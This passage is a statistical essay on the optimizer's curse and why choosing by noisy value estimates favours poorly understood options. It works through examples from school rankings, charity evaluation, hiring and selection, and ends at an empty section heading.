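# Why choosing by noisy value estimates favors the least understood options

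## Choosing the highest estimate when estimates are noisy

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It can happen even to a careful analyst with no bias towards optimism, because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high than if it is too low. A more contested idea is that this way of choosing favours the options people understand least. Estimates tend to have larger errors when people know little about an option, and large errors produce many of the very high estimates. Novel engineering projects, speculative charitable programmes and untried plans may therefore be chosen more often than their real value justifies.

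### Small schools at the top of the table

A well-documented example comes from American education. In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began funding small schools across the United States, and other foundations and the federal Department of Education joined in. Robelen (2005), in *Gates High Schools Get Mixed Review in Study*, reported that the foundation had spent about $1 billion on its high-school campaign by November 2005. One argument for the policy was that small schools were overrepresented among the top-scoring schools.

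The statistician Howard Wainer and his colleague Harris Zwerling tested that argument on Pennsylvania's public schools. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes how they ranked 1,662 schools by mean fifth-grade score. Six of the top 50 were among the smallest 3 percent of schools, four times as many as expected if size were unrelated to scores. But nine of the bottom 50 were also among the smallest 3 percent. Across all the schools, fifth-grade scores hardly changed with enrolment. In eleventh grade, larger schools did better on average, perhaps because a small high school cannot employ as many specialist teachers.

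Small schools crowd both ends of the table because their averages vary more by chance. A school's score is the mean over its pupils, and the standard deviation of that mean is σ/√n, where σ is the spread among individual pupils and n is the number tested. Chance variation is therefore four times as large for a school that tests 16 children as for one that tests 256. A few gifted or unruly children can put a small school at either end of the table, while a large school stays near the middle. Wainer finds the same pattern in kidney cancer, where the US counties with the lowest and highest rates are mostly rural and thinly populated. The statistician Andrew Gelman uses the cancer example in his teaching and remarks that most of his students get it wrong every year (Gelman, 2005).

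Each year from 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils' test scores had risen most since the previous spring. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, followed 840 elementary schools over four years of the scheme. Of the smallest tenth, 27.7 percent won at least once, and the smallest schools were 23 times more likely to win than the largest. Average gains in mathematics did not differ significantly with school size, but the variance of those gains was more than four times as great among the smallest tenth as among the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to its weakest schools, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40 percent. Even more of the smallest schools would have received teams if the state had not required statistical significance for this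 sanction, a requirement it did not apply to the prizes.

Wainer blames the billion dollars on ignorance of the formula σ/√n, which is probably too strong. He acknowledges that supporters made many claims for small schools and that he addressed only one. Some later evaluations were also favourable. MDRC's *Small Schools* cites a 2014 study of New York City in which graduation rates improved by 9.5 percent at small schools, and Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* describes another New York study that found gains in achievement. Sampling noise invalidates only the argument that small schools' place at the top of a ranking shows that small size improves performance.

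### Error, real variation and outcome risk

An option's true value is what it would be worth on average if someone chose it. A value estimate is the number an analyst or program assigns to it beforehand, and it equals the true value plus an error. Smith and Winkler (2006), whose paper *The Optimizer's Curse* seems to have introduced the term, treat the true value as the answer an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Their example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), is a $50,000 consulting study used in place of an analysis costing millions.

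The error spread is the standard deviation of an estimate's error, which is roughly the size of a typical error. It is large for poorly understood options. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero over all the estimates the same method might have produced for the same option. That is, E[V | μ] = μ, where V is the estimate and μ is the true value.

People call an option "uncertain" for different reasons, and only one of them is error in its estimated value. If a lottery ticket has its odds and prizes printed on the back, anyone can calculate its true value exactly, so the error is zero, even though the buyer will almost certainly lose. The buyer still faces outcome risk, which is the spread of possible results after the choice is made. Outcome risk doesn't cause systematic disappointment by itself, because over enough tickets the winnings average out to the calculated value.

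Real variation is how much the true values differ between options. Young companies, for example, vary enormously in what they will eventually be worth, and they would still vary if an analyst could value each of them perfectly. Real variation makes searching worthwhile, because without it no option would be better than another.

A list of estimates mixes real variation with error. If the two are independent, their variances add, but the list alone doesn't show how much of the total comes from each. Kane and Staiger separated them by following schools over several years, reasoning that only lasting differences between schools would show up year after year. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 56 percent of the variance in average gains came from factors that did not persist, compared with 34 percent among the largest fifth. One of their examples of such a factor is a dog barking in the parking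 lot on the day of the test. A given gap in measured gains is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference when both schools are small.

Outcome risk mainly makes it harder to check an estimate afterwards. A project that disappoints may have had an accurate estimate and bad luck. Smith and Winkler point out that the true value of a chosen option is typically never revealed. People see the realised result instead, and a decision counts as a disappointment when that result falls short of the estimate. A single shortfall combines estimation error with luck, but the luck tends to average out over many decisions.

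### The basic result

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate will therefore expect 0.85 on average and receive zero. The highest estimate is too high seven times in eight, because it falls below zero only when all three errors are negative.

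The gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. With ten equally good options, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations of the error above the true value. With 30 options it is about two, a figure given in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

Ben-Haim's notes include a short proof that compares the option with the highest estimate, the winner, to the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or equal error spreads.

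Even when estimates are unbiased, the highest ones tend to be too high. An estimation method is unbiased if, for any given true value, its estimates average out to that value. But a chooser has only the estimate and must infer the true value from it. Among options with very high estimates, a disproportionate number are there because of a lucky error, so their true values average less than their estimates. The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves estimates towards what is typical for their class.

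Three identical options are an extreme case because every method of choosing does equally well. Smith and Winkler also spaced the true values apart, keeping the error spread at 1. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave this average disappointment as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler corrected the figure in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) and noted that disappointment fades more slowly with separation than they had first reported. Ben-Haim's notes still have the old numbers. At a separation of 3.0, the chooser is right 98 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

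Online experiments have the same structure. A company that runs an A/B test shows different versions of a page to different users, keeps the version that does best, and then wants to know how much it gained. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared ways of estimating that gain in simulations, some calibrated to data from a testing platform. Using the winner's measured result as the estimate worked best when the versions differed widely. When they were similar, it worked better to split the data, using one part to pick the winner and another to estimate its value.

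### Overestimation, over-selection and loss

Discussions of the optimizer's curse often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The overestimation claim is that the chosen option is worth less, on average, than its estimate. The over-selection claim is that choosers pick poorly understood options more often than they would if they knew the true values. The loss claim is that the choice is worse than some available alternative.

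Overestimation can occur without the other two. In the example with three equal options, the top estimate is too high by 0.85, but every option has the same error spread, so no class of options has an advantage. The chooser also loses nothing, since all three options are worth zero. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the chooser would obtain an average true value of 0.46 even if every wrong pick landed on the worst option, compared with zero for picking at random. Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will bring, and that the decision itself may be sound. The overestimate is still a problem for a finance department that budgets on it.

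Over-selection can also occur without loss. If North Carolina's schools had all been equally good, small schools would still have dominated the list of winners, but a family that chose a school from that list would have been no worse off than its neighbours. A foundation that paid to break up large schools because of the list would have lost its money, because it could have kept the money instead.

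All three claims can hold at once only if the poorly understood options are both more numerous among the top estimates and worse than the options they displace. Both conditions are met in a small invented example with one thoroughly understood option, which has a true value of 0.5 and no estimation error, and three speculative options, which have true values of zero and an error spread of 1. About two times in three, at least one speculative estimate exceeds 0.5, and the chooser takes an option worth zero instead of the one worth 0.5.

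The example stipulates that the speculative options are worthless, but the important condition is that some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) says that the curse leads to predictably wrong choices, rather than just inflated expectations, only when reliability varies enough between options. The comment cites Denrell and Liu's *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). If an extreme score is a sign of a noisy measurement, the highest scorer may be a worse choice than someone who scored slightly lower.

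### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Suppose a firm considers 100 projects, builds the ten with the highest estimates, and finds that they deliver a fifth less than it expected. Its analysts may have inflated all 100 estimates by the same proportion. Or their estimates may have been right on average, but choosing the highest ones favored projects they had overestimated. The firm can't tell which happened from the ten results alone, because it would also need to know what the 90 projects it didn't build were worth. The two causes need different corrections. Cutting every estimate by the same percentage corrects uniform optimism and doesn't change the ranking, while correcting for selection cuts the least reliable estimates most and can change which projects are chosen.

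Project records almost never include the true values of the options that were passed over. Cost overruns on built projects can show that estimates were too favourable, but they cannot by themselves show that selection was the cause. In computer experiments, the experimenter can often compute the true value of every option, including those the program passed over, and can measure overestimation, over-selection and loss separately. But the experimenter also designed the setting, so the results may not carry over to choices outside it.

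Other evidence falls somewhere between. Laboratory tests of molecules that a program ranked highly can show how many of them live up to their scores. The tests provide evidence about over-selection or loss only if the laboratory also tests lower-ranked molecules. In experiments with language models, researchers can compare the highest-scored answer with the others when someone can check which are correct, but checking research ideas is itself a matter of judgement. Charity evaluators have thought hard about how to treat speculative programmes, and their practice helps show which corrections people find workable, but they also seldom learn the true values. Mathematical analysis can establish which of the three claims follows from given assumptions, but not whether real errors satisfy those assumptions.

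The arithmetic applies to a chooser who takes the option with the highest estimate. Experiments on human choice address whether people choose this way, and people do not always do so. If they avoid unknown odds, their caution could offset some of the advantage that large errors give to unfamiliar options.

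## Mathematical analysis: why uncertain options win too often

### One known option against ten noisy ones

Suppose a chooser can value one option exactly and ten others only roughly. All eleven have the same true value, and the ten errors are independent and as likely to be negative as positive. The known option has the highest estimate only if all ten of the others come out too low. The chance of that is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A chooser who knew the true values and broke the tie at random would pick the known option 1 time in 11.

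The known option can lose most of the time even when it is the best one. If the errors are normally distributed and the known option is better than each of the ten others by one standard deviation of the error, each noisy estimate has a 0.841 probability of falling below the known value. The known option is chosen only if all ten estimates fall below it, which has a probability of 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent. The other 82 percent of the time, the chooser picks an option that is worth one standard deviation less.

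The multiplication follows from Ben-Haim's result that the chance of the highest of several independent estimates falling below some level is the product of each estimate's chance of falling below it. By the same rule, the known option needs a lead of about 1.5 standard deviations of the error to win half the time against ten options with noisy estimates, and about 2.5 against a hundred.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. The other nine hold 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's rolls, five of these labels were above 50 and the highest was 60, so the accurately labeled box ranked sixth although it held the most gold. Over many repetitions, it would have the highest label only about 4 percent of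 the time.

Large errors give an option an advantage when it has several competitors, but not when it has only one. If a noisy option faces one known option of the same true value, each wins half the time. If it faces ten such options, it still wins half the time, instead of 1 time in 11, because it beats all ten whenever its error is positive. Its negative errors are just as large, but they only move it to the bottom of the list, and coming last is no worse than coming second.

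### How much of a high estimate to believe

The noisy options in these examples were all equally good, so a high estimate didn't indicate quality. When true values vary, a simple model with normal distributions shows how much of a high estimate is due to luck rather than true value.

Let the true values μ in a class have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the errors in the estimates V be independent of the true values, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Together, m and τ describe the chooser's prior, or what the chooser believes about the class before evaluating any particular member.

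The chooser sees V and wants to know the average true value of options with that estimate. The variance of V is τ² + σ². The only thing V and μ have in common is μ itself, so their covariance is τ². In the normal case, the best prediction of μ from V is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of V:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + σ²/τ²)

This slope is the shrinkage weight, and the corrected estimate is

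m + w(V − m).

V − m is an option's apparent lead over the average of its class, and w is the fraction of that lead the chooser should believe. The ratio σ²/τ² compares the variance of the errors with the variance of the true values. With no error, the ratio is zero, w is 1, and the chooser should accept the estimate unchanged. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, so on average half of any apparent lead is error. If the errors are much larger than the real differences between options, w is close to zero, and the evaluation adds almost no information beyond the class average.

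Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by these corrected estimates and call the method "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the error spread are right, the corrected estimate is the option's expected true value given what the chooser has seen. The top-ranked option is then the one worth most on average, and its true value no longer tends to fall short of its estimate, however many options the chooser compared. If every option has the same prior and the same error spread, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged and affects only what the chooser expects to get.

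### A simulated charity evaluator

*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses this model to simulate a charity evaluator who compares programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. The true values average zero and have a spread of 100 lives. In the first version, the evaluator estimates the value of 30 programmes, each with an error spread of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked programme was about 50 lives, or roughly 25 percent of its true value. The formula gives the same percentage, since a weight of 0.8 makes the estimate 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the programme's expected true value. The evaluator still found the truly best programme slightly more than half the time, and choosing the programme with the highest estimate was still the right policy.

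In the second version, 15 of the 30 programmes are speculative, with an error spread of 200. The other 15 are well tested and keep their error spread of 50. The true values of both groups come from the same distribution, so neither group is better on average. If the evaluator knew the true values, each group would supply the winner half the time. When the evaluator ranked programmes by their raw estimates, the top speculative programme placed above the top well-tested one in 93 percent of runs. About 70 percent of the time, the evaluator picked the worse of these two.

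titotal then counted the lives saved by three policies. One was to fund whichever programme had the highest estimate, another was to fund the leading speculative programme, and the third was to fund the leading well-tested programme and ignore the speculative ones altogether. Ignoring the speculative programmes worked best and saved nearly twice as many lives. An evaluator who threw away half the options did much better than one who considered all of them and believed the numbers.

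### Deriving the result without a computer

The normal model explains these results. Raw estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 lives, for the well-tested programmes and √(100² + 200²), or about 224, for the speculative ones. The highest of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The highest estimate therefore averages about 194 lives among the well-tested programmes and about 388 among the speculative ones. With a gap that wide, the leading speculative programme nearly always has the higher estimate.

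Each leader's expected true value is its estimate multiplied by the shrinkage weight. The weight is 1/(1 + 50²/100²), or 0.8, for the well-tested programmes and 1/(1 + 200²/100²), or 0.2, for the speculative ones. The well-tested leader's expected true value is therefore 0.8 × 194, about 155 lives. The speculative leader's is 0.2 × 388, about 78, so roughly 310 of its apparent 388 lives are error.

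By this arithmetic, an evaluator who always funds the highest raw estimate saves about 89 lives. This is slightly more than 78 because the well-tested leader ranks higher in 7 percent of runs and tends to be a very good programme when it does. The evaluator overestimates the benefit, expecting to save about 390 lives, and over-selects speculative programmes, picking them 93 percent of the time instead of 50. Leaving them out would have saved 155 lives, and tossing a coin between the two leaders would have saved about 116.

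As the error spread grows, the leader's estimated value rises on average, while its true value falls. The table shows both averages for the leader of 15 programmes, with the spread of true values fixed at 100.

| Error spread | Shrinkage weight | Leader's estimate | Leader's true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 174 | 174 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 194 | 155 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 245 | 123 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 388 | 78 |
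| 400 | 0.06 | 716 | 42 |

A chooser who sees only the estimates would prefer the bottom row, where the evaluations are least accurate. Both classes contain equally good programmes, but the programme with the highest estimate in the bottom row is worth a quarter as much as the one in the top row, because with an error spread of 400 the chooser is picking almost at random.

### After correction, the best understood options win

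Shrinkage reverses the speculative programmes' advantage. Multiplying each group's raw spread by its weight, 0.8 for the well-tested programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, gives corrected spreads of about 89 and 45, so the well-tested programmes now supply most of the top scores. With these weights and a prior average of zero, a speculative programme needs four times the raw estimate of a well-tested one to rank equally with it.

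When titotal reran the simulation with the correction, the evaluator picked the well-tested leader 90 percent of the time and the better of the two leaders 75 percent of the time. The model implies that the first figure should be about 93 percent, because the correction reverses the two-to-one ratio between the two spreads, so the 90 is probably rounded. The corrected evaluator also saved more lives than any of the three original policies, though by the arithmetic above it beats always funding the well-tested leader by only about 157 lives to 155. Nearly all the benefit comes from no longer being misled by the speculative estimates.

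A proper correction favours the class that is measured more accurately, even when both classes are equally good. Both contain excellent programmes, but the evaluator can find them only where the evaluations are informative. If a class's estimates are pure noise, every corrected estimate equals the class average, so the evaluator has no reason to single out any member.

Someone who knew the true values would pick speculative programmes more often than the corrected evaluator does. The speculative leader is the better of the two in about a quarter of runs, but the evaluator can't tell which runs those are, so choosing it more often would save fewer lives on average. Better evaluations could recover some of the loss. With perfect knowledge of all 30 programmes, the evaluator would save about 204 lives.

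The same reversal appears in research on hiring and college admissions. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) analyses two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality. The decision-maker judges one group less precisely, perhaps for lack of experience with it. If the decision-maker selects fewer than half of all candidates, ranking by raw estimates takes too few from the group that is easier to judge. Ranking by expected quality, which requires knowing the error spreads, takes too few from the group that is harder to judge. Both results flip when the decision-maker selects more than half, because the group with more scattered scores is also overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, where candidates are rejected.

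Some decision-makers have to rank by raw estimates even if they know that some are noisier than others. A college that admits students on a standardized test, for example, may not be allowed to treat the same score differently for different groups. In such cases, Emelianov and colleagues prove that requiring equal selection rates across groups raises the average quality of those selected, provided the groups differ only in how precisely the test measures them. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the error spreads, and it helps for much the same reason that tossing a coin between the two charities does. A decision-maker who already ranks by expected quality can't gain from it.

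Economists had much earlier described the disadvantage of being hard to judge. In Edmund Phelps's wage model, as summarised by Emelianov and colleagues, an employer pays workers their expected productivity, so among workers with high scores, those from the group the employer measures less precisely receive less. *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) applied similar reasoning to hiring. Employers in its model judge applicants from their own background more accurately, but they don't prefer them, and everyone knows that the groups are equally able. When an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that applicant is still likely to share the employer's background. Cornell and Welch expect this to happen most in sectors where quality matters a great deal but is hard to observe.

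Large errors therefore help an option when the chooser ranks by raw estimates and hurt it when the chooser fully corrects those estimates. A partial correction can leave much of the problem in place. If the evaluator in the simulation believes the speculative error spread is 100 when it is really 200, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the evaluator still picks the speculative leader in about 69 percent of runs. The advantage moves to the well-tested programmes only if the evaluator puts the speculative error spread above about 122.

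### Assumptions behind the derivation

Over-selection follows mathematically if the chooser ranks by raw estimates, the classes have the same distribution of true values, and the errors are independent with different spreads. The proof can't establish that any real set of options meets those conditions. titotal gives a deliberately silly example of classes that differ in true value: someone can be extremely certain that buying themselves an Xbox will save no lives, but that doesn't make it a better use of money than malaria vaccines. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can also change the result.

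How often the known option wins depends a good deal on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. If the ten noisy estimates in the opening example all shared a single error, they would be too high or too low together, and the known option would win half the time instead of 1 time in 1,024. Real estimates probably fall somewhere between these cases, since estimates for programmes of the same kind often rely on the same studies or assumptions. titotal warns that a correction that ignores this overlap will be too severe.

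An evaluator also needs values for τ and σ, which can't be worked out from the estimates alone. The best source would be a record of past estimates alongside actual results, but such records mostly exist where uncertainty was already small. titotal describes this as a kind of trap, since a correction built on guesses adds new errors and could make the ranking worse. Charity evaluators disagree about whether to attempt the correction.

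The derivation assumes true values are fixed before anyone chooses, but people can respond to how they are selected. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who can improve their quality through effort, which is a burden to them. The decision-maker ranks candidates by expected quality, so without this effort the group that is harder to judge would be under-represented. When the reward is large and effort is equally burdensome for everyone, that group works harder on average and ends up over-represented. If effort is less burdensome for one group, that group wins more places, and the difference in error spreads hardly matters. A firm proposing an engineering design might also work harder because the design's estimate is noisy.

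Perhaps the most important assumption is that errors are unrelated to what the chooser is looking for. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a constructed counterexample. A decision-maker uses a statistical model to choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. The model is accurate and well calibrated on historical data in which treatments were random, and the decision-maker uses separate data to choose the treatment and to evaluate it. Yet the treatment that looks best has a true outcome of zero. If the truly best level is 0.5, the predicted outcome at the chosen level is three-quarters of the best achievable one. Because the model is accurate overall but badly wrong at the point the optimization selects, a shrinkage weight based on its overall accuracy would be close to 1 and would barely correct the error.

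## Mathematical analysis: when the effect disappears or reverses

### Few candidates or generous cuts

A noisy option with symmetric errors is chosen only half the time against a single competitor of equal true value. If the noisy option is truly better, noise makes it less likely to be chosen. A programme that saves 100 more lives than a known alternative will be chosen 98 percent of the time with an error spread of 50, but only 69 percent of the time with an error spread of 200. A programme that saves 100 fewer lives will be chosen 2 percent of the time with the smaller spread and 31 percent with the larger. Larger errors move both figures towards 50 percent but never past it, so noise can't make the worse of two options the more likely choice.

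Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. Firms compete for first place, and each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of firms grows, a high mean matters less, and eventually the firm with the highest variance is likely to come first even if its mean is low. March modelled results instead of estimates, but the highest of many noisy estimates behaves the same way.

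When a chooser ranks candidates from two equally good groups by raw estimates, the noisier group gains only if fewer than half of all candidates get in, and it loses if more than half do. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the imbalance can become.

In one of their examples, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 3 in the noisier group and 0.2 in the other. The noisier group contains 40 percent of the candidates. Selecting the 10 percent with the highest estimates would admit about 23 percent of the noisier group and 1 percent of the other. Selecting the top 90 percent would admit about 77 percent and 99 percent. A funder that rejects only the lowest-rated tenth of proposals would therefore reject mostly proposals from the group it understands least.

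A higher bar normally raises the average quality of admitted candidates, but in this example it can lower that average. Emelianov and colleagues found that average quality rises as the share admitted goes from 10 to 30 percent. Under the normal model, it rises from about 0.57 to 0.76 standard deviations above the average of all candidates. At 10 percent, nearly everyone above the bar comes from the noisier group, and most of them cleared it by luck. A slightly lower bar lets in good candidates whose estimates are accurate.

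### How much extra variety makes up for extra error

An option's novelty alone doesn't justify discounting its estimated value. In titotal's simulation, the speculative programmes did badly because their estimates were less accurate and their true values were no more varied than those of the well-tested ones. The true values of untried options may vary more than those of familiar ones, in which case the best untried options are worth more.

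The comparison depends on the spread of the corrected estimates in each class, which is τ²/√(τ² + σ²) when the true values have a spread of τ and the errors have a spread of σ. For the well-tested programmes, where τ is 100 and σ is 50, the corrected spread is about 89 lives. A speculative class with an error spread of 200 has the same corrected spread if its true values have a spread of about 149. The leader of 15 speculative programmes is then worth as much on average as the leader of 15 well-tested ones, about 155 lives. If the spread of true values is 200, the speculative leader is worth about 245 lives on average.

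The table gives the break-even spread for several error spreads. In every row, the leading programme of 15 has an average true value of 155 lives.

| Error spread | Break-even spread of true values | Shrinkage weight | Leader's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 0.80 | 194 |
| 100 | 117 | 0.58 | 268 |
| 200 | 149 | 0.36 | 433 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.20 | 776 |

The break-even spread rises much more slowly than the error spread. A class with errors eight times as large needs only twice the spread in its true values to produce an equally good leader. The speculative class could also break even through a higher average. With an error spread of 200 and the same spread of true values as before, its programmes would need to save 78 more lives on average than the well-tested ones.

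Even at the break-even point, raw estimates are a poor guide. The highest estimate averages 433 for speculative programmes and 194 for well-tested ones, so an evaluator who took these estimates at face value would almost always fund the speculative programme. Always funding the top-ranked programme from the same class would save about 155 lives, while correcting both top estimates and funding the programme with the higher result would save about 183.

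A correction that assumes the classes are equally good can do harm when they aren't. Emelianov and colleagues tested this on nearly 385,000 results from India's 2009 joint entrance exam for engineering colleges. They treated each grade as a candidate's true quality and added artificial errors to produce the estimates. Men's grades had a higher average and a wider spread than women's. When the errors were of similar size for both groups, selecting men and women at equal rates lowered the average quality of a small selection by about 2 percent. When the errors for women were much larger, equal rates raised it by up to about 30 percent.

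### When the highest score is a bad sign

Within a class, the normal model implies that a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. This can fail when the chooser can't tell which estimates are unreliable. Suppose an evaluator has equal numbers of well-tested and speculative programmes, with error spreads of 50 and 400, but doesn't know which are which. True values average zero with a spread of 100 in both classes. About half the programmes with an estimate of 180 are well tested, and the average true value at that estimate is about 81 lives. At an estimate of 400, only about 1 programme in 100 is well tested, and the average true value is about 26 lives. The average is lower at 400 because an estimate that high is much more likely to come from a speculative programme, whose estimate is mostly error.

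Denrell and Liu find a similar pattern in a model of success, where the people with the highest expected merit rank just below the very top performers. Liu and Tsay explain that performance in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early success reinforces itself, for instance through word of mouth. Because the strength of this reinforcement varies more than merit does, the very top performers tend to be people whose early luck was strongly reinforced.

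One example is an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than about 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position next time. The model is only one possible explanation for this observed pattern. Some top-20 songs may have been novelties that no act could repeat.

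Forecasters can be hard to rank for the same reason. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts a huge hit may be a poor forecaster. A person who often makes extreme predictions will occasionally get one right, while a careful forecaster may never make such a prediction.

Keeping the labels solves the problem in the example of the two kinds of programme. An evaluator who knows that the programme with an estimate of 400 is speculative can give it a shrinkage weight of about 0.06. But the evaluator has to know how unreliable each estimate is, and that may be unclear for unfamiliar options.

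### Rare successes and rare blunders

Errors may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so that enormous ones are rare but not negligible. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) study firms that are equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and all firms draw their luck from the same distribution. They examine what share of the firms above a given level of performance are skilled.

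Whether higher performance is stronger evidence of skill depends on the tail of the distribution of luck. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 76 percent of the firms that perform above 1 are skilled, as are about 94 percent of those that perform above 3. If luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very heavy tails, the share is 67 percent above 1, 59 percent above 3 and 53 percent above 10. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share approaches one half as the level rises if and only if luck is "long-tailed", meaning that luck known to exceed a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by another point too. One extra point of skill then makes almost no difference to which firms exceed that level.

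Another simulation followed an industry of 50 firms in which new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth each period. When each firm kept the same heavy-tailed luck for its whole life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and later fell back almost to one half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. But when every firm drew new luck each period, the skilled share kept rising, even with heavy tails. Re-evaluating an option therefore helps if the new evaluation has different errors, but not if it repeats the same analysis with the same faulty assumption.

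Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect from heavy tails in the errors. Suppose that 1 speculative programme in 100 saves 1,000 lives and the rest save none. The class then averages 10 lives with a standard deviation of about 100, close to the figures in titotal's simulation. Suppose also that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 200. A programme with an estimate of 1,000 almost certainly does save 1,000 lives, because a worthless one would need an error of five standard deviations to reach that estimate. The usual shrinkage formula, which assumes normal true values, would reduce the estimate to about 206 lives, which is far too low. It would reduce an estimate of 400 to about 87 lives, which is too high, because programmes with that estimate save less than one life on average.

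Searching more widely now favours the speculative class. The top-ranked of 15 speculative programmes is worth about 140 lives on average, slightly less than the top-ranked of 15 well-tested ones. With 100 programmes in each class, the top-ranked speculative programme is worth about 630 lives and the top-ranked well-tested one about 224. A large search will probably include at least one of the rare successes, and that programme's estimate will usually be higher than those inflated by error.

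Much of this advantage disappears if the errors also have a heavy tail. Suppose that 1 estimate in 100 contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 1,000 lives. An estimate of about 1,000 is then as likely to be a blunder as a success, so the option saves about 500 lives on average. If 5 in 100 contain such a blunder, only about 1 in 6 estimates of that size is real. Whether to trust a very high estimate therefore depends on whether options that good are more common than errors that large. This is hard to judge for untried options, because people have seen few examples of either.

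### Choosing without a prior

All these corrections require some belief about the true values, but analysts may know how accurate a measuring method is without knowing what values to expect. In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) ask what a chooser should do in that case. The chooser sees one estimate of each option and knows the distribution of each estimate's error, which averages zero, but assumes nothing about the true values.

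A rule's regret is the true value of the best option minus the average true value of the option the rule leads to. Because the true values could be anything, rules are compared by their largest regret over all possible sets of true values. Even with only two options, this worst-case regret can be arbitrarily many times larger for choosing the highest estimate than for the best possible rule.

The proof compares an option known to be worth zero with a noisy one whose errors are very lopsided. In one version, the estimate is 1 too low 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it is too high by between 1 and about 66 million, so the errors average zero. If the noisy option is really worth slightly less than 1, its estimate is usually just below zero, and a chooser who takes the highest estimate rejects it 95 percent of the time. The worst-case regret is about 0.95. Adding a bonus of 0.9 to the noisy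 option's estimate would reduce it to about 0.095.

When the estimate is usually slightly too low and occasionally far too high, the usual rule picks the noisy option too seldom. If the errors are reversed, the rule picks it too often, and the chooser should subtract 0.9 from the estimate. The errors have the same spread in both cases, so the direction of the correction depends on their skew.

Mahdian and colleagues propose adjusting each estimate by a fixed amount that depends only on that option's error distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, the adjustment is zero, however wide the errors are. When all the errors are symmetric, their rule therefore picks the option with the highest estimate, and they prove that its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the smallest any rule could achieve.

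Taking the highest estimate is proven to have at most 24 times the worst-case regret of the best possible rule when there are two options, and at most 57,000 times in general. This guarantee is very weak. If the best possible rule had a worst-case regret of 10 lives, the theorem would still allow 240 with two options, or 570,000 with many. The real factor may be far smaller, but it isn't always 1. When a noisy estimate is off by exactly 1 in either direction, a chooser who sometimes picks at random can halve the worst-case regret of any fixed rule.

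The result is compatible with titotal's simulation, in which the errors were symmetric and choosing by the raw estimates saved little more than half as many lives as choosing by corrected ones. This is because titotal averaged over true values drawn from a known distribution, whereas the theorem concerns the worst possible true values. A chooser who has no idea what speculative programmes are worth has no basis for shrinking their estimated values towards an average. But few choosers know that little, and an evaluator with reason to think a programme is unlikely to save a million lives should use that information.

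### Choosing more than once

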